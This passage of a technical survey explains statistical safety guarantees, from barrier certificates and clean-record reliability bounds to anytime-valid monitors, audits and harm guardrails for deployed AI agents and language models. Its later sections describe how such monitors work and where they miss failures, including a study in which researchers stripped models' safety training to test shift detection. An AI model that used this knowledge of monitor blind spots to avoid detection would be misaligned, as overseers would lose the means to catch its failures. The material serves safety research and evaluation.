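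In the same finite-time paper, Wu and colleagues also estimate the drift condition directly, by averaging the barrier over sampled next states. They include an allowance τ for the sampling error and prove a guarantee for one step only. Over many steps, an error of τ per step would add up like the allowance c in the earlier finite-time bound. The engineer could try to remove it by requiring the estimated average to fall by τ, but this is impossible where the barrier is already below τ, because the average would have to be negative.

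The barrier for the example walk avoids this problem because the walk's structure is known except for the probability of a rise, and an error in that probability changes the barrier's average in proportion to the barrier's value. If the true probability is 0.4, the barrier built for 0.42 falls by 1.3 percent per step on average at every position, which leaves a margin even where the barrier's value is small.

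### Unknown equations and unknown transitions

The engineer may not know the equations either. *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (Lefringhausen, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the equations are polynomials with unknown constants and that the engineer sees only noisy measurements of part of the state. The method starts with prior probabilities for the constants, updates them with the data, and draws values from the result, so that each draw gives one plausible version of the system. It uses 696 of these versions to find a barrier and its invariant set, then tests the barrier on 232 fresh ones. If the barrier passes every test, the set is invariant for the true system with probability at least 95 percent, at a confidence of 99.9 percent.

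This system has measurement noise but no random disturbances, so a correct barrier keeps it in the invariant set forever. The only risk is that the barrier is wrong. In 50 repetitions on a nerve cell model, each with 2,000 measurements, 36 barriers passed the tests, and all 36 were valid for the true system. However, the 95 percent figure depends on the prior, because the proof treats the true constants as a random draw from it. If the prior almost excludes the true constants, the fresh test versions will probably omit them too.

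Kueffner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes that have finitely many states. Each state offers a choice of actions, and each action determines the probabilities of the possible next states. The engineer knows which transitions are possible but must learn their probabilities from repeated runs. They want to find the highest probability, over all ways of choosing actions, that the system ever reaches a given set of states. If these states are unsafe, this is the worst-case probability of escape over infinite time.

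Earlier methods for this problem sample some transitions, compute confidence intervals for the transition probabilities, and use these to bound the answer. If the bounds are too far apart, they collect more samples and repeat. Most of them use the full δ for the intervals in every round, which is the same mistake as checking an ordinary test repeatedly. Kueffner and colleagues prove that for a broad class of intervals, including the usual ones, there are transition probabilities that the intervals are certain to miss at some point if sampling continues forever. This invalidates the correctness proofs of most earlier methods. The same paper reports no case in which the actual programs reliably fail, because these programs use very wide intervals.

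Their own method divides δ once among all state-action pairs and runs a confidence sequence for each pair. The most efficient version tests whole distributions over the next state. As in the confidence sequence for the walk, a bettor plays one game against each candidate distribution. Each payoff is the probability she predicted for the next state, divided by the candidate's. The method discards every candidate against which her wealth reaches 1/δ′, where δ′ is the pair's share of δ, and calculates the escape bounds from the rest. Averaged over the benchmark models, this version needed 1.3 times as many samples as the best method for each model, while an earlier method with a sound division of δ needed 50 times as many.

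The infinite-time bound depends heavily on the engineer knowing which transitions are possible. Suppose the data only show that an unseen jump to an unsafe state has a probability of at most 0.1 percent. If the system keeps returning to a state where this jump might occur, the worst-case escape probability is 100 percent, and the same is true for any limit above zero, even one in a billion. To get a useful bound, the engineer must exclude the jump altogether. The data can exclude it if the engineer knows a lower limit p_min on the probability of every possible transition. Once the lower confidence limits for the observed next states add up to more than 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is too small for another next state.

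The method also needs data from every state that affects the answer, including those close to unsafe states. Kueffner and colleagues let their algorithm enter unsafe states freely and reset the system after each run, which is possible in a simulator but not on a working power grid. A bound computed from simulator data applies to the grid only if the two have the same transition probabilities. Kueffner and colleagues leave to future work the case where these probabilities change over time.

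## Risk per step and the length of the future

An engineer who keeps measuring a system while it runs doesn't have to assume that its probabilities never change. But this usually gives a step-risk guarantee: with confidence 1 − δ, the risk of failure on the next step is at most r at every time. An escape bound instead limits the probability that the system ever escapes to at most ε. The two are easily confused because both cover an unlimited future, but neither implies the other.

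A system with a constant escape risk of one in a million per step satisfies the step-risk guarantee with r equal to that risk, yet it is sure to escape eventually. The example walk has only a 1.7 percent chance of ever escaping, but it satisfies no step-risk guarantee with r below 40 percent, because at 9 it has a 40 percent chance of escaping on the next step.

### Certifying a safety margin

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) gives a step-risk guarantee for a robot that plans with an inaccurate model of its own motion. The controller uses a control barrier function h and can only predict its next value, so it requires the prediction, minus a margin c, to be at least a times the present value. The barrier loss is the amount by which the actual next value falls short of the prediction. If the loss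 never exceeds the margin, h never becomes negative and the robot stays safe.

A large margin forces detours, and a small one may not cover the model's errors. The engineer knows one margin, c_max, that is always large enough. The controller starts with c_max and looks for a smaller margin that the next loss will exceed with probability at most r, given the history. This probability is the margin's exceedance risk.

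For each candidate margin, the null hypothesis is that the exceedance risk is at least q at every step, with q chosen somewhat below r. The evidence against it starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by

1 + λ(q − Z),

where Z is 1 if the loss exceeded the candidate and 0 otherwise. Under the null the evidence is a test supermartingale, and the controller certifies the candidate when it reaches 1/δ. In one example, q is 10 percent and λ is 1/2. A step without an exceedance multiplies the evidence by 1.05, and an exceedance multiplies it by 0.55. With δ = 5 percent, 62 steps in a row without an exceedance are enough.

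Testing several candidate margins at once does not increase the error bound δ. A loss that exceeds a large margin also exceeds every smaller one, so the evidence for a larger margin is at least as strong as the evidence for a smaller one. If any inadequate margin is certified, the evidence for the largest inadequate margin must therefore also have reached 1/δ.

A certificate only shows that the risk was below q at some point during the test. By the two-worlds argument, data alone cannot show that it is still low, so Trakas and colleagues assume a known limit on how fast it can rise. If the risk was p_s at an earlier step s, the risk now is at most

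p_s + L_x × (change in state) + L_u × (change in action) + Δ_t,

where L_x and L_u are known constants and Δ_t allows for changes in the disturbances. The controller uses a certified margin only while the possible rise is at most r − q, and otherwise returns to c_max. It also starts new tests at regular intervals, and their shares of δ shrink fast enough to add up to δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the exceedance risk of the margin in use is then at most r at every step, for an unlimited time.

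### Crossing a maze

Trakas and colleagues simulate a wheeled robot crossing a maze of walls and cones, nine metres square. At each step of 0.2 seconds, a random disturbance shifts the robot by up to c_max = 1 centimetre. The table gives averages over 200 runs with r = 30 percent, q = 25 percent and δ = 20 percent. Quantile tracking, an existing method, adjusts the margin so that losses exceed it about 30 percent of the time in the long run, but it does not limit the risk at each moment.

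| Margin | Average size | Crossing time | Steps that break the barrier condition | Runs with risk above 30% at some step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always c_max | 1 cm | 54.4 s | 0% | 0% |
| Certified, simple limit on the rise in risk | 0.97 cm | 54.4 s | 0.1% | 0% |
| Certified, limit based on the obstacles' shapes | 0.52 cm | 51.3 s | 7.4% | 0% |
| Quantile tracking | 0.50 cm | 51.2 s | 8.0% | 65.5% |

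With the better limit on the rise, the certified robot is almost as fast as the one that uses quantile tracking, and its risk stays below 30 percent in every run. With the simple limit, the controller hardly ever uses a smaller margin. The benefit therefore depends on how much the engineer knows about changes in the risk and on how fast the disturbances can change. In a related experiment, raising the limit on how fast the disturbances can change tenfold increased the average margin from 0.62 to almost 1 centimetre. When the researchers ignored possible rises and kept using old certificates, the risk exceeded 30 percent in 12 percent of these runs.

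### From step risk to escape

Trakas and colleagues also derive an escape bound from their guarantee. The probability of escape within T steps is at most

δ + 1 − (1 − r)^(T − n_0)

for T above n_0, and zero before that. Here n_0 is the smallest number of steps in which the evidence could reach 1/δ. Until then the controller uses c_max and runs no risk. In the maze, the largest λ is 1.05, so a step can multiply the evidence by at most 1.2625, and n_0 is 7. The bound then grows as follows:

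| Steps | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1.4 s | 1.6 s | 1.8 s | 2.0 s | 2.2 s | 2.4 s |
| Escape bound | 0% | 50% | 71% | 86% | 96% | 100% |

One crossing takes more than 250 steps. In the five settings that the paper compares in detail, the bound reaches 100 percent after at most 27 steps, and it takes that long only with the smallest δ, 2.5 percent. With r = 10 percent, the lowest value in the wider experiments, the bound can take up to 109 steps, or about 22 seconds, to reach 100 percent.

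Yet every robot with a certified margin reached its goal without touching an obstacle. The bound is so high because it counts every exceedance as an escape. In the maze, a is 0.75 and the loss is never more than 1 centimetre, so an exceedance of a half-centimetre margin can make h negative only if h is already below about 0.67 centimetres. Using this fact in a proof would require a bound on how often the robot comes that close to the edge, and a bound on the step risk does not provide one.

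Under the same assumptions, a robot that always uses c_max stays in the safe set forever. Using the certified margins instead saves about three seconds per crossing but loses that guarantee. A compromise would be to allow smaller margins on at most N steps in the robot's lifetime. The probability of ever escaping would then be at most δ + 1 − (1 − r)^N.

### What a clean record can show

Many systems have no barrier function, only a record of how long they have run without failing. Suppose that each step fails independently with the same unknown probability r, and that n steps have passed without a failure. The chance of such a record is (1 − r)^n. The 95 percent upper limit on r is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

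r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The 200 maze runs without a violation, for example, give an upper limit of 1.5 percent on the probability of a violation in a run.

This limit also corresponds to a bet. Suppose someone bets against a failure rate of r by staking all her wealth on each step being clean. Each clean step multiplies her wealth by 1/(1 − r), and the first failure reduces it to zero. Her wealth reaches 20 after about 3/r clean steps. The engineer can therefore recalculate the limit after every step, as long as nothing has failed. After one failure this bet can provide no further evidence, so Trakas and colleagues use smaller bets.

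If r is at its upper limit, the probability of at least one failure in the next m steps is

1 − (1 − r)^m = 1 − 0.05^(m/n).

For m = n the bound is 95 percent, and it stays below 5 percent only while m is at most about n/58. A year without failures therefore supports a 5 percent bound for about the next six days, but the bound for the whole following year is 95 percent. The limit on r also has a 5 percent chance of being wrong.

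To bound the failure probability by ε with confidence 1 − δ, an engineer needs ln(1/δ)/ln(1/(1 − ε)) clean steps for each future step:

| Failure bound ε | δ = 5% | δ = 1% | δ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58 | 90 | 135 |
| 1% | 298 | 458 | 687 |
| 0.1% | 2,994 | 4,603 | 6,904 |

Dividing δ by 50 slightly more than doubles the length of the record needed, while dividing ε by 50 multiplies it by more than 50, and no finite record is long enough for an unlimited future.

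### The debate over ultra-high dependability

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. Civil aircraft equipment had to have a catastrophic failure rate below 10^−9 per hour, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that software met this requirement. They did not consider it excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

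They averaged over all possible failure rates, weighted by how well each rate explains the clean record. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the rate, the probability of surviving another t hours after t_0 clean hours is

t_0/(t_0 + t).

The odds of surviving another period as long as the first are therefore even, and a 95 percent chance of survival extends only to t_0/19. This is longer than n/58 because the calculation averages over the plausible rates instead of taking one near the top of the range. But the probability of survival also tends to zero as t grows. For even odds of a billion more hours without failure, the observer must already have seen a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

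Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the difficulty. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure at the 40th failure, and 70 times at the 130th. Frequent faults tend to show up first, so each later repair improves the system less. In a separate data set from large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so an engineer cannot simply apply the program's earlier record to the repaired version.

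Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the question and found that their basic message still held. They denied having set fixed limits such as 10^−4 or 10^−5 failures per demand, a common reading of their work, because what an engineer can show depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the procedure for deciding what counts as a failure can be trusted. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses failure-free tests to derive bounds that account for the assessor's doubts about whether the tests are independent.

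In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini also wanted to give more weight to the probability of perfection, the probability that a program has no faults. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) had compared evidence of this kind with estimates of failure rates. A program without faults never fails, so the probability of perfection is a lower bound on the probability of surviving forever, which makes it a horizon-free guarantee.

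A clean record does little to establish that a program is perfect. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that a program is perfect or that it fails once in a million steps. After 3,000 clean steps, the probability of perfection has risen from 50 percent to 50.07 percent. Three million clean steps would raise it to 95 percent, but only to 50.07 percent if the alternative were one failure in a billion steps.

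Most of the evidence for perfection therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as a mathematical proof or the record of similar products. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) studies the use of such records, which are usually short. If all ten products of a development method have succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives the next product an 11 in 12 chance of success, or about 92 percent.

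### Risks with a finite sum

Let r_t now be the probability that a system escapes on step t, given that it has stayed safe until then. The probability that it never escapes is

(1 − r_1) × (1 − r_2) × (1 − r_3) × ...

This product is above zero exactly when every r_t is below 1 and the sum of all the r_t is finite. So if a system's escape probability is below 100 percent, its step risks must have a finite sum.

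Escape can be certain even if the risks tend to zero. If r_t is 0.01/t, the risks add up to infinity and escape is certain, although the probability of escape within a billion steps is only about 19 percent. If r_t is 0.01/t², the risks add up to 0.016, and the escape probability is at most 1.6 percent.

An engineer cannot establish such a decline by counting clean steps. After t clean steps the 95 percent limit is about 3/t, and no valid limit based on the count alone can be lower. The sum of 3/t over all steps is also infinite. To show that the risk at step 1,000 is at most 0.01/1,000², or one in a hundred million, the engineer would need about 300 million clean steps. The number of clean steps needed grows with the square of t, but the system has completed only t steps by then.

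A barrier certificate bounds the sum of the r_t without requiring their individual values. In the example walk, the risk at 9 never falls, but the walk becomes less likely to be there over time, so nearly all of its escape probability comes from the first 100 steps. Limiting the number of risky steps also makes the sum finite. Wu and colleagues do this by steering the system into a robust invariant set.

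### An error budget for successive updates

A statistician can choose a formula that makes the error probabilities of her tests shrink, but an engineer can't shrink a system's risks that way. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use the statistician's freedom for a system whose control policy an engineer keeps replacing. They count a policy as safe if its expected total cost over its run, with each later step weighted a little less, is at most a fixed limit.

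The engineer trains each new policy in a simulator, which may be inaccurate, and must decide whether to deploy it in the real environment without trying it there first. The test uses only data from the policy already in operation. If the old policy takes an action with probability 0.5 and the new one would take it with probability 0.6, that action gets a weight of 1.2. The test multiplies each cost in a run by the product of the weights so far. The average weighted cost equals the new policy's expected cost in the real environment. A betting confidence sequence gives an upper limit on this average, and the engineer deploys the new policy once the limit is low enough.

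If every test had the same error probability, the total would eventually exceed 1. The simplest solution is to divide a lifetime budget δ so that test k, counting from 1, gets

δ/(k(k + 1)).

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), these shares add up to exactly δ. With the experiments' budget of 7.5 percent, the first test gets 3.75 percent, the second 1.25 percent and the thousandth less than one in ten million. The amount of data a test needs grows roughly with the logarithm of 1 divided by its share, so the thousandth test needs only about five times as much data as the first if the policies are otherwise equally easy to approve. Reducing a physical failure rate by the same factor, about 500,000, would require making the system itself safer.

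When a test approves a policy, Tangri and Calliess also pass its share of the error budget on to the next test. The total risk stays within the budget because the proof only has to bound the probability of the first wrong approval. Every earlier approval was correct, so those tests used none of the budget. In a long series of approvals, each test's share settles at about 65 percent of the whole budget instead of shrinking towards zero. After a rejection, the next test can reuse the data already collected, but the share used to test the rejected policy is lost.

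The initial policy has a separate allowance of 2.5 percent, so the probability that any policy ever deployed exceeds the cost limit is at most 10 percent. The researchers tested the method on a simulated running robot, a navigation task and a grid of icy tiles, with 20 repetitions each. For each task, they used a second, deliberately optimistic simulator as the training environment. The method met its lifetime guarantee in all three tasks and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. A method that trained directly in the real environment earned the most reward, but often deployed policies above the cost limit. An older method with a separate test for each update stayed safe but hardly improved.

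These results are weak evidence for the 10 percent bound. Even if none of 20 repetitions had a violation, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the violation rate would be about 14 percent. The proof also assumes that the product of the weights never exceeds a cap, which was about 2.7 in the experiments. If the product never exceeded the cap, the average weight after capping would be 1, but it was 0.80 for the running robot, 0.92 for the navigation task and 0.98 for the icy grid. Capping can make the estimated cost of a new policy too low. If the missing weight were spread evenly over the running robot's steps, the test could miss a cost of up to 20, four times the limit of 5, but only if the robot incurred a cost at every affected step.

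The lifetime guarantee also limits expected cost, not the probability of escape. The running robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step on which it moves faster than 3.21 metres per second, and each later step counts 1 percent less than the one before. A policy that breaks this speed limit on 5 percent of its steps has an expected cost of about 5, so it is safe by this definition even though it is practically certain to break the limit over an unlimited run.

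To bound the probability of escape, an engineer could assign a cost of 1 at the moment of escape and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an escape within T steps has a discounted cost of at least 0.99^T. By Markov's inequality, a policy with an expected discounted cost of at most 0.01 escapes within T steps with probability at most 0.01/0.99^T. This bound is 2.7 percent after 100 steps but reaches 100 percent after about 460. A control barrier function with a factor a below 1 gives no horizon-free bound for the same reason.

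Tangri and Calliess also assume that the data come from independent runs and that the real environment never changes. They leave to future work systems that run continuously without resets in changing environments.

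## What has been built for deployed AI systems

A software agent that reads documents, runs code and talks to strangers has no known equations of motion, and no short list of numbers describes its state. Researchers have used Ville's inequality in two approaches to bounding the risk from such an agent. One is to consider many theories of how the world works and act on the most cautious one still consistent with the data. The other is to treat the agent as a black box and run sequential tests on its scored behaviour.

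### A harm bound from many theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start from a countable list of theories. Each theory i assigns a probability P_i(z) to every possible sequence of observations z, and an engineer gives each theory a prior probability P(i). After the agent has observed z, Bayes' rule gives each theory the posterior probability

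P(i | z) = P(i)P_i(z) / sum over all j of P(j)P_j(z).

The observations may depend on one another and on the agent's actions. The main assumption is that one theory on the list, called i*, is true and has a prior above zero.

Bad luck can lower the true theory's posterior, because the data sometimes favour a rival. To see how far it can fall, turn the formula upside down:

P(i*) / P(i* | z) = sum over all j of P(j) × P_j(z)/P_i*(z).

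The right-hand side is the wealth of a bettor who divides £1 among the theories in proportion to their priors and bets each share on its theory against i*. If i* is true, none of these bets makes money on average, so her wealth is a test supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The true theory's posterior therefore stays above δ × P(i*) at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Bengio and colleagues prove this by showing directly that the inverse posterior does not rise on average.

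Now let h_i be the probability of harm from a proposed action according to theory i, given the history. Since the true theory is on the list, P(i* | z) × h_i* is at most the largest value of P(i | z) × h_i. Dividing by the lower limit on the posterior gives

h_i* ≤ [largest value of P(i | z) × h_i] / (δ × P(i*)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds at every step and for every action the agent might consider.

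A second bound, which is usually much tighter, uses only the theories with the highest posteriors. A theory is in this set if its posterior is at least a share s of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If s is below δ × P(i*), the true theory always stays in the set, because its posterior exceeds s and the combined posterior never exceeds 1. The true probability of harm is then at most the highest h_i in the set.

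If the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and δ is 0.05, its posterior has at least a 95 percent chance of staying above 0.0005 forever. The table shows four theories at some later time and the harm each predicts from an action.

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.1% | 0.00095 |
| B | 4.9% | 2% | 0.00098 |
| C | 0.09% | 30% | 0.00027 |
| D | 0.01% | 90% | 0.00009 |

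The average prediction, weighted by the posteriors, is only 0.23 percent. The first bound is 0.00098/0.0005, or 1.96, which gives no information. With s = 0.0004, the second method keeps A, B and C and gives a bound of 30 percent. A guardrail that allows at most 1 percent would block the action, which would be the correct decision if C is true. If further data lower C's posterior below 0.0004, the bound drops to 2 percent.

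This lower bound on the posterior cannot be raised in general. Suppose the true theory gives the first observation a probability of 5 percent, a rival with a prior of 99 percent gives it a probability of 100 percent, and the two theories make the same predictions afterwards. The observation occurs with probability 5 percent, and if it does, the true theory's posterior drops from 1 percent to 0.0505 percent and never recovers.

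To choose s, the engineer needs a lower limit on the prior of the true theory without knowing which theory that is. A longer list of theories is more likely to contain the true one but leaves less prior probability for each. Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a game in which an agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps and dies if a reward exceeds a threshold. The game has 1,024 equally likely theories, so δ = 5 percent requires s below 0.00005. With s close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With s close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as one based on the average prediction, but the theorem gives no guarantee for any s above 1/1,024.

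### When no theory is true

If the true theory is missing from the list, the posterior may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a list with only two theories, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. If the theories give heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and have equal priors, the odds in favour of the heads-biased theory are 1.5 to the power of the number of heads minus the number of tails. A lead of 20 heads makes them about 3,300 to 1. A fair coin eventually produces a lead of any size in either direction, so each theory looks almost certain infinitely often.

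The harm bound can also be wrong without warning. Suppose the example walk moves one unit at a time under every theory. From 8 or lower, the next step is safe under all of them, so the bound is zero. If the real walk can also make the rare jump to 10 described earlier, the first evidence of this is the escape. Every theory assigned that observation a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule no longer yields a posterior.

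An engineer can test whether the list is missing the true theory by betting against each theory on it separately and tracking the lowest wealth among those bets, which is an e-process. A high value is evidence that the true theory is missing, but a low value doesn't show that it is present. By the two-worlds argument, current data also can't distinguish a theory in which nothing changes from one in which the world changes next year, so the engineer has to decide beforehand how plausible such a change is.

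Even with the right theory on the list, this is only a step-risk guarantee, which bounds the probability of harm from each action but not the probability that harm ever occurs. A guardrail could give an escape bound by becoming stricter over time. If it allows an action at step t only when the harm bound is at most 0.01/(t(t + 1)), the probability of ever causing harm is at most δ + 1 percent. By step 1,000, the limit on the harm bound is about one in a hundred million. The guardrail would then block nearly everything except actions that are almost perfectly safe under every plausible theory, such as doing nothing.

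Alternatively, h_i could be the probability under theory i that the agent ever causes harm from now on. The proof allows this, since h_i can be any function of the theory and the history. But each theory would then have to describe all future users and actions, and the engineer would need a barrier certificate or some other way to calculate this probability under each theory.

### Audits that choose their own test cases

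An auditor can grade an AI system's answers without a theory of the world. Experts' time is expensive, so auditors often grade only 10 to 50 cases and choose each one based on earlier results. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) examine what auditors can conclude from such a small and deliberately unrepresentative sample.

In the paper, a failure mode is a group of requests that makes up at least a chosen share of use (5 percent in the experiments) and on which the system's average score is below a threshold q. The "model's null" is that no failure mode exists. Under this null, every group the auditor may choose has an average score of at least q, so a bet on lower scores makes no money on average, however she chooses the groups.

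Suppose q is 0.83, each answer is right or wrong, and the auditor bets as if accuracy were 60 percent. A wrong answer multiplies her wealth by 0.4/0.17, or 2.35, and a right one by 0.6/0.83, or 0.72. Four wrong answers in a row raise her wealth from 1 to 31, enough to reject the model's null at the 5 percent level. For a group where the system is right only 58 percent of the time, she needs about 18 cases on average to reject the null.

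Finding no failure proves little by itself, since the auditor may have looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues therefore add an "auditor's null", which states that by case m at the latest, her strategy has found a failure mode, and every group she picks from then on has an average score below q. If she rejects the null, the system has passed her audit. They prove that before case m, no valid test can reject the null with a probability above the false-alarm level, even when the null is false, because she might still be about to find a failure. She therefore starts testing it at case m, betting on high scores.

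Passing an audit is evidence of general robustness only if the auditor's strategy is good. If her strategy is sure to find a failure mode eventually whenever one exists, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as m grows. With a weak strategy, both can be false, because the system may have a failure mode that she never finds.

Zhou and colleagues simulated a system that answers questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and gave it a weakness in chemistry. Auditors who fixed their sampling plans in advance often passed the flawed system. Adaptive auditors, who used each grade to decide where to look next, found the weakness more often. An auditor who already knew the weakness was in chemistry needed only 15 to 25 cases to detect it.

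The second experiment used a language-model pipeline that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Across 81 notes and 28 categories, its output matched human annotations 88 percent of the time, but the rate by category ranged from 58 to 100 percent. An adaptive auditor that was not given the categories still came to sample the low-accuracy ones most often, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between sampling frequency and accuracy.

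The false-alarm guarantee holds no matter when the auditor stops, but only if the system stays the same during the audit. A passed audit also does not cover requests that make up less than the chosen share of use, and with q = 0.83 it allows up to 17 percent of answers to be wrong. If the auditor raises q to 0.999, she needs about 3,000 correct answers in a row after case m, and a system that just meets this standard would still fail on one in every thousand requests.

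### Monitoring language models and agents

Monitors for systems already in use differ in what they observe and how long their guarantees last.

| What the method observes | Null hypothesis | Guarantee | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verifier's score after each action of an agent | This run will succeed | Limited chance of stopping a successful run | One run of any length |
| A safety score while a model writes | This output is safe | Limited chance of flagging a safe output | One output |
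| Risk scores for each search and tool call | None; past runs set a limit for the scores | Limited average rate of accepted failures | The next run |
| Scored answers of two models to the same prompts | The score distributions differ by at most a tolerance | Limited chance of a false alarm | Unlimited |
| A few true labels in each round, plus machine-made ones | Average risk so far never exceeds its normal level by more than a tolerance | Limited chance of a false alarm | Unlimited |
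| True labels for a random sample of recent requests | None; the method calculates an upper limit on recent risk | The limit is correct at every step | A chosen number of steps |
| A system's interactions with its surroundings | None; the method infers hidden risks | Hidden risks stay within budget | A chosen number of steps |

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) monitors agents that work through a task one action at a time. A second model, the verifier, scores each action. E-valuator measures the evidence against success by dividing the probability of the scores so far among failed runs by their probability among successful runs. For a run that will succeed, this likelihood ratio is a martingale, so stopping runs when the ratio reaches 1/α would stop at most a fraction α of successful runs.

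The monitor has to estimate the ratio from past runs, and an estimate need not be a martingale. A monitor that used a variant of Ville's threshold exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate on two of three data sets. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set their threshold using the highest values the estimated ratio reached in past successful runs, with a margin for sampling error. For a 5 percent false-alarm level, their settings require at least 116 such runs.

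With an allowed false-alarm rate of 40 percent on HotpotQA, a question-answering data set, the monitor stopped 78 percent of failing runs and 31 percent of successful ones. A monitor that calibrated the raw verifier score in the same way stopped 36 and 12 percent, respectively. The guarantee applies to each run separately, so at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, an agent that would otherwise complete a hundred tasks a day could still lose five of them to false alarms.

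Simpler monitors can compete with E-valuator's. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that raise an alarm as soon as a safety score falls below one fixed threshold, calibrated on past outputs. On mathematical problems, E-valuator's monitors caught more wrong solutions, but the simpler ones raised alarms earlier, about halfway through a solution. This comparison of speed counts only the failures that each monitor catches, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases, but late, appears slower.

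How well the monitors worked depended more on the score they used than on the statistical method. They caught nearly all harmful outputs in one data set using a verifier trained for the task, but fewer than 80 percent in another using a general safety classifier. On mathematical problems, at a false-alarm level of about 30 percent, they caught over 90 percent of wrong solutions using a dedicated verifier and about half using the model's own confidence in its words.

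Scores for the final answer can also miss earlier errors, such as retrieving the wrong document. In *ToolChain-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) score every step taken by agents that search for documents and call software tools before they answer. They combine the scores as one minus the product of (1 − score), so ten steps that each score 5 percent give about 40 percent for the run. They also build a supermartingale alarm that can stop a run early. Their basic guarantee requires past and future runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. They note that this condition often fails because documents, tools and users change.

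An auditor may instead want to know whether a model still behaves as it did when a regulator approved it. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, send the same prompts to the approved model and the current one and score both answers, for example for toxicity. If the scores are b and b′, the test multiplies its wealth by

[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^d.

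Here φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier answers to tell the two models apart, and d is the tolerated difference. Under the null hypothesis, the average of φ(b) − φ(b′) is at most d. The expected payoff is then at most (1 + d)/e^d, which never exceeds 1.

Richter and colleagues further trained three models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each. With a tolerance of zero and up to 2,000 answers, the test detected even the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original almost 80 percent of the time. The false-alarm rate for unchanged models stayed below 5 percent. An alarm means only that the model's behaviour has changed, which may be an improvement. A dangerous model that stays the same triggers no alarm.

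### Risk that changes after deployment

A company that calibrates a threshold once and uses it indefinitely relies on conditions staying the same. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) drops this assumption and notes that unpredictable future risks make any safety assurance much harder. A false-alarm guarantee can still hold under such changes, because it only applies while the risk is acceptable.

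*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee of this kind. In each round, people label a few of the system's outputs and another model labels many more. The monitor estimates the error rate from the model's labels, then uses the outputs that people labeled to correct for the model's bias. It raises an alarm when a confidence sequence shows that the average risk since deployment exceeds its normal level by more than a tolerance. The limit on false alarms holds however the data change and however poor the model's labels are.

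The long-run average reacts slowly, however. Suppose the risk is 1 percent for 1,000 rounds and then jumps to 11 percent, with a tolerance of 2 percentage points. The average stays within the tolerance for another 250 rounds, so even a monitor with perfect information would not raise an alarm during that time.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that lets a system continue only while an upper limit on its error rate, calculated from a window of recent requests, is low enough. Otherwise the system hands requests to people, and the controller may retrain it or restore an earlier version. Too few labels leave the limit high, so the system can continue only when there is enough evidence that its error rate is low. However, the limit covers only recent errors and gives no bound on the next request.

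In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) try to extend such guarantees into the future. Their method treats the risks from a system's data, hardware and models as hidden quantities, infers them from the system's interactions, and adjusts the system when they look too high. To keep all three risks within budget for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ, the method must keep each risk's estimated probability of exceeding its budget at each step at or below δ/(3T) minus an allowance for estimation error.

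This again sums the risks per step. With δ = 5 percent, the probability of each violation can be at most one in 60,000 for T = 1,000 and one in 60 million for T = 1,000,000. An engineer would need about 180,000 steps without a violation to show from that record alone that a constant risk is below one in 60,000.

Banerjee and Raju also prove a result with no end time. Let V_t measure how far the estimated risks exceed their budgets, and suppose that

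E[V_{t+1} | F_t] ≤ aV_t + c,

with a below 1. The average of V_t then settles at or below c/(1 − a). By Markov's inequality, the chance that V_t is at least v at a late time is at most about c/((1 − a)v). This does not bound the chance that V_t ever reaches v. If V_t equals v with probability 1/1,000 at each step, independently, and is zero otherwise, the condition holds with a = 0 and c = v/1,000. The formula gives 0.1 percent, yet V_t is certain to reach v eventually.

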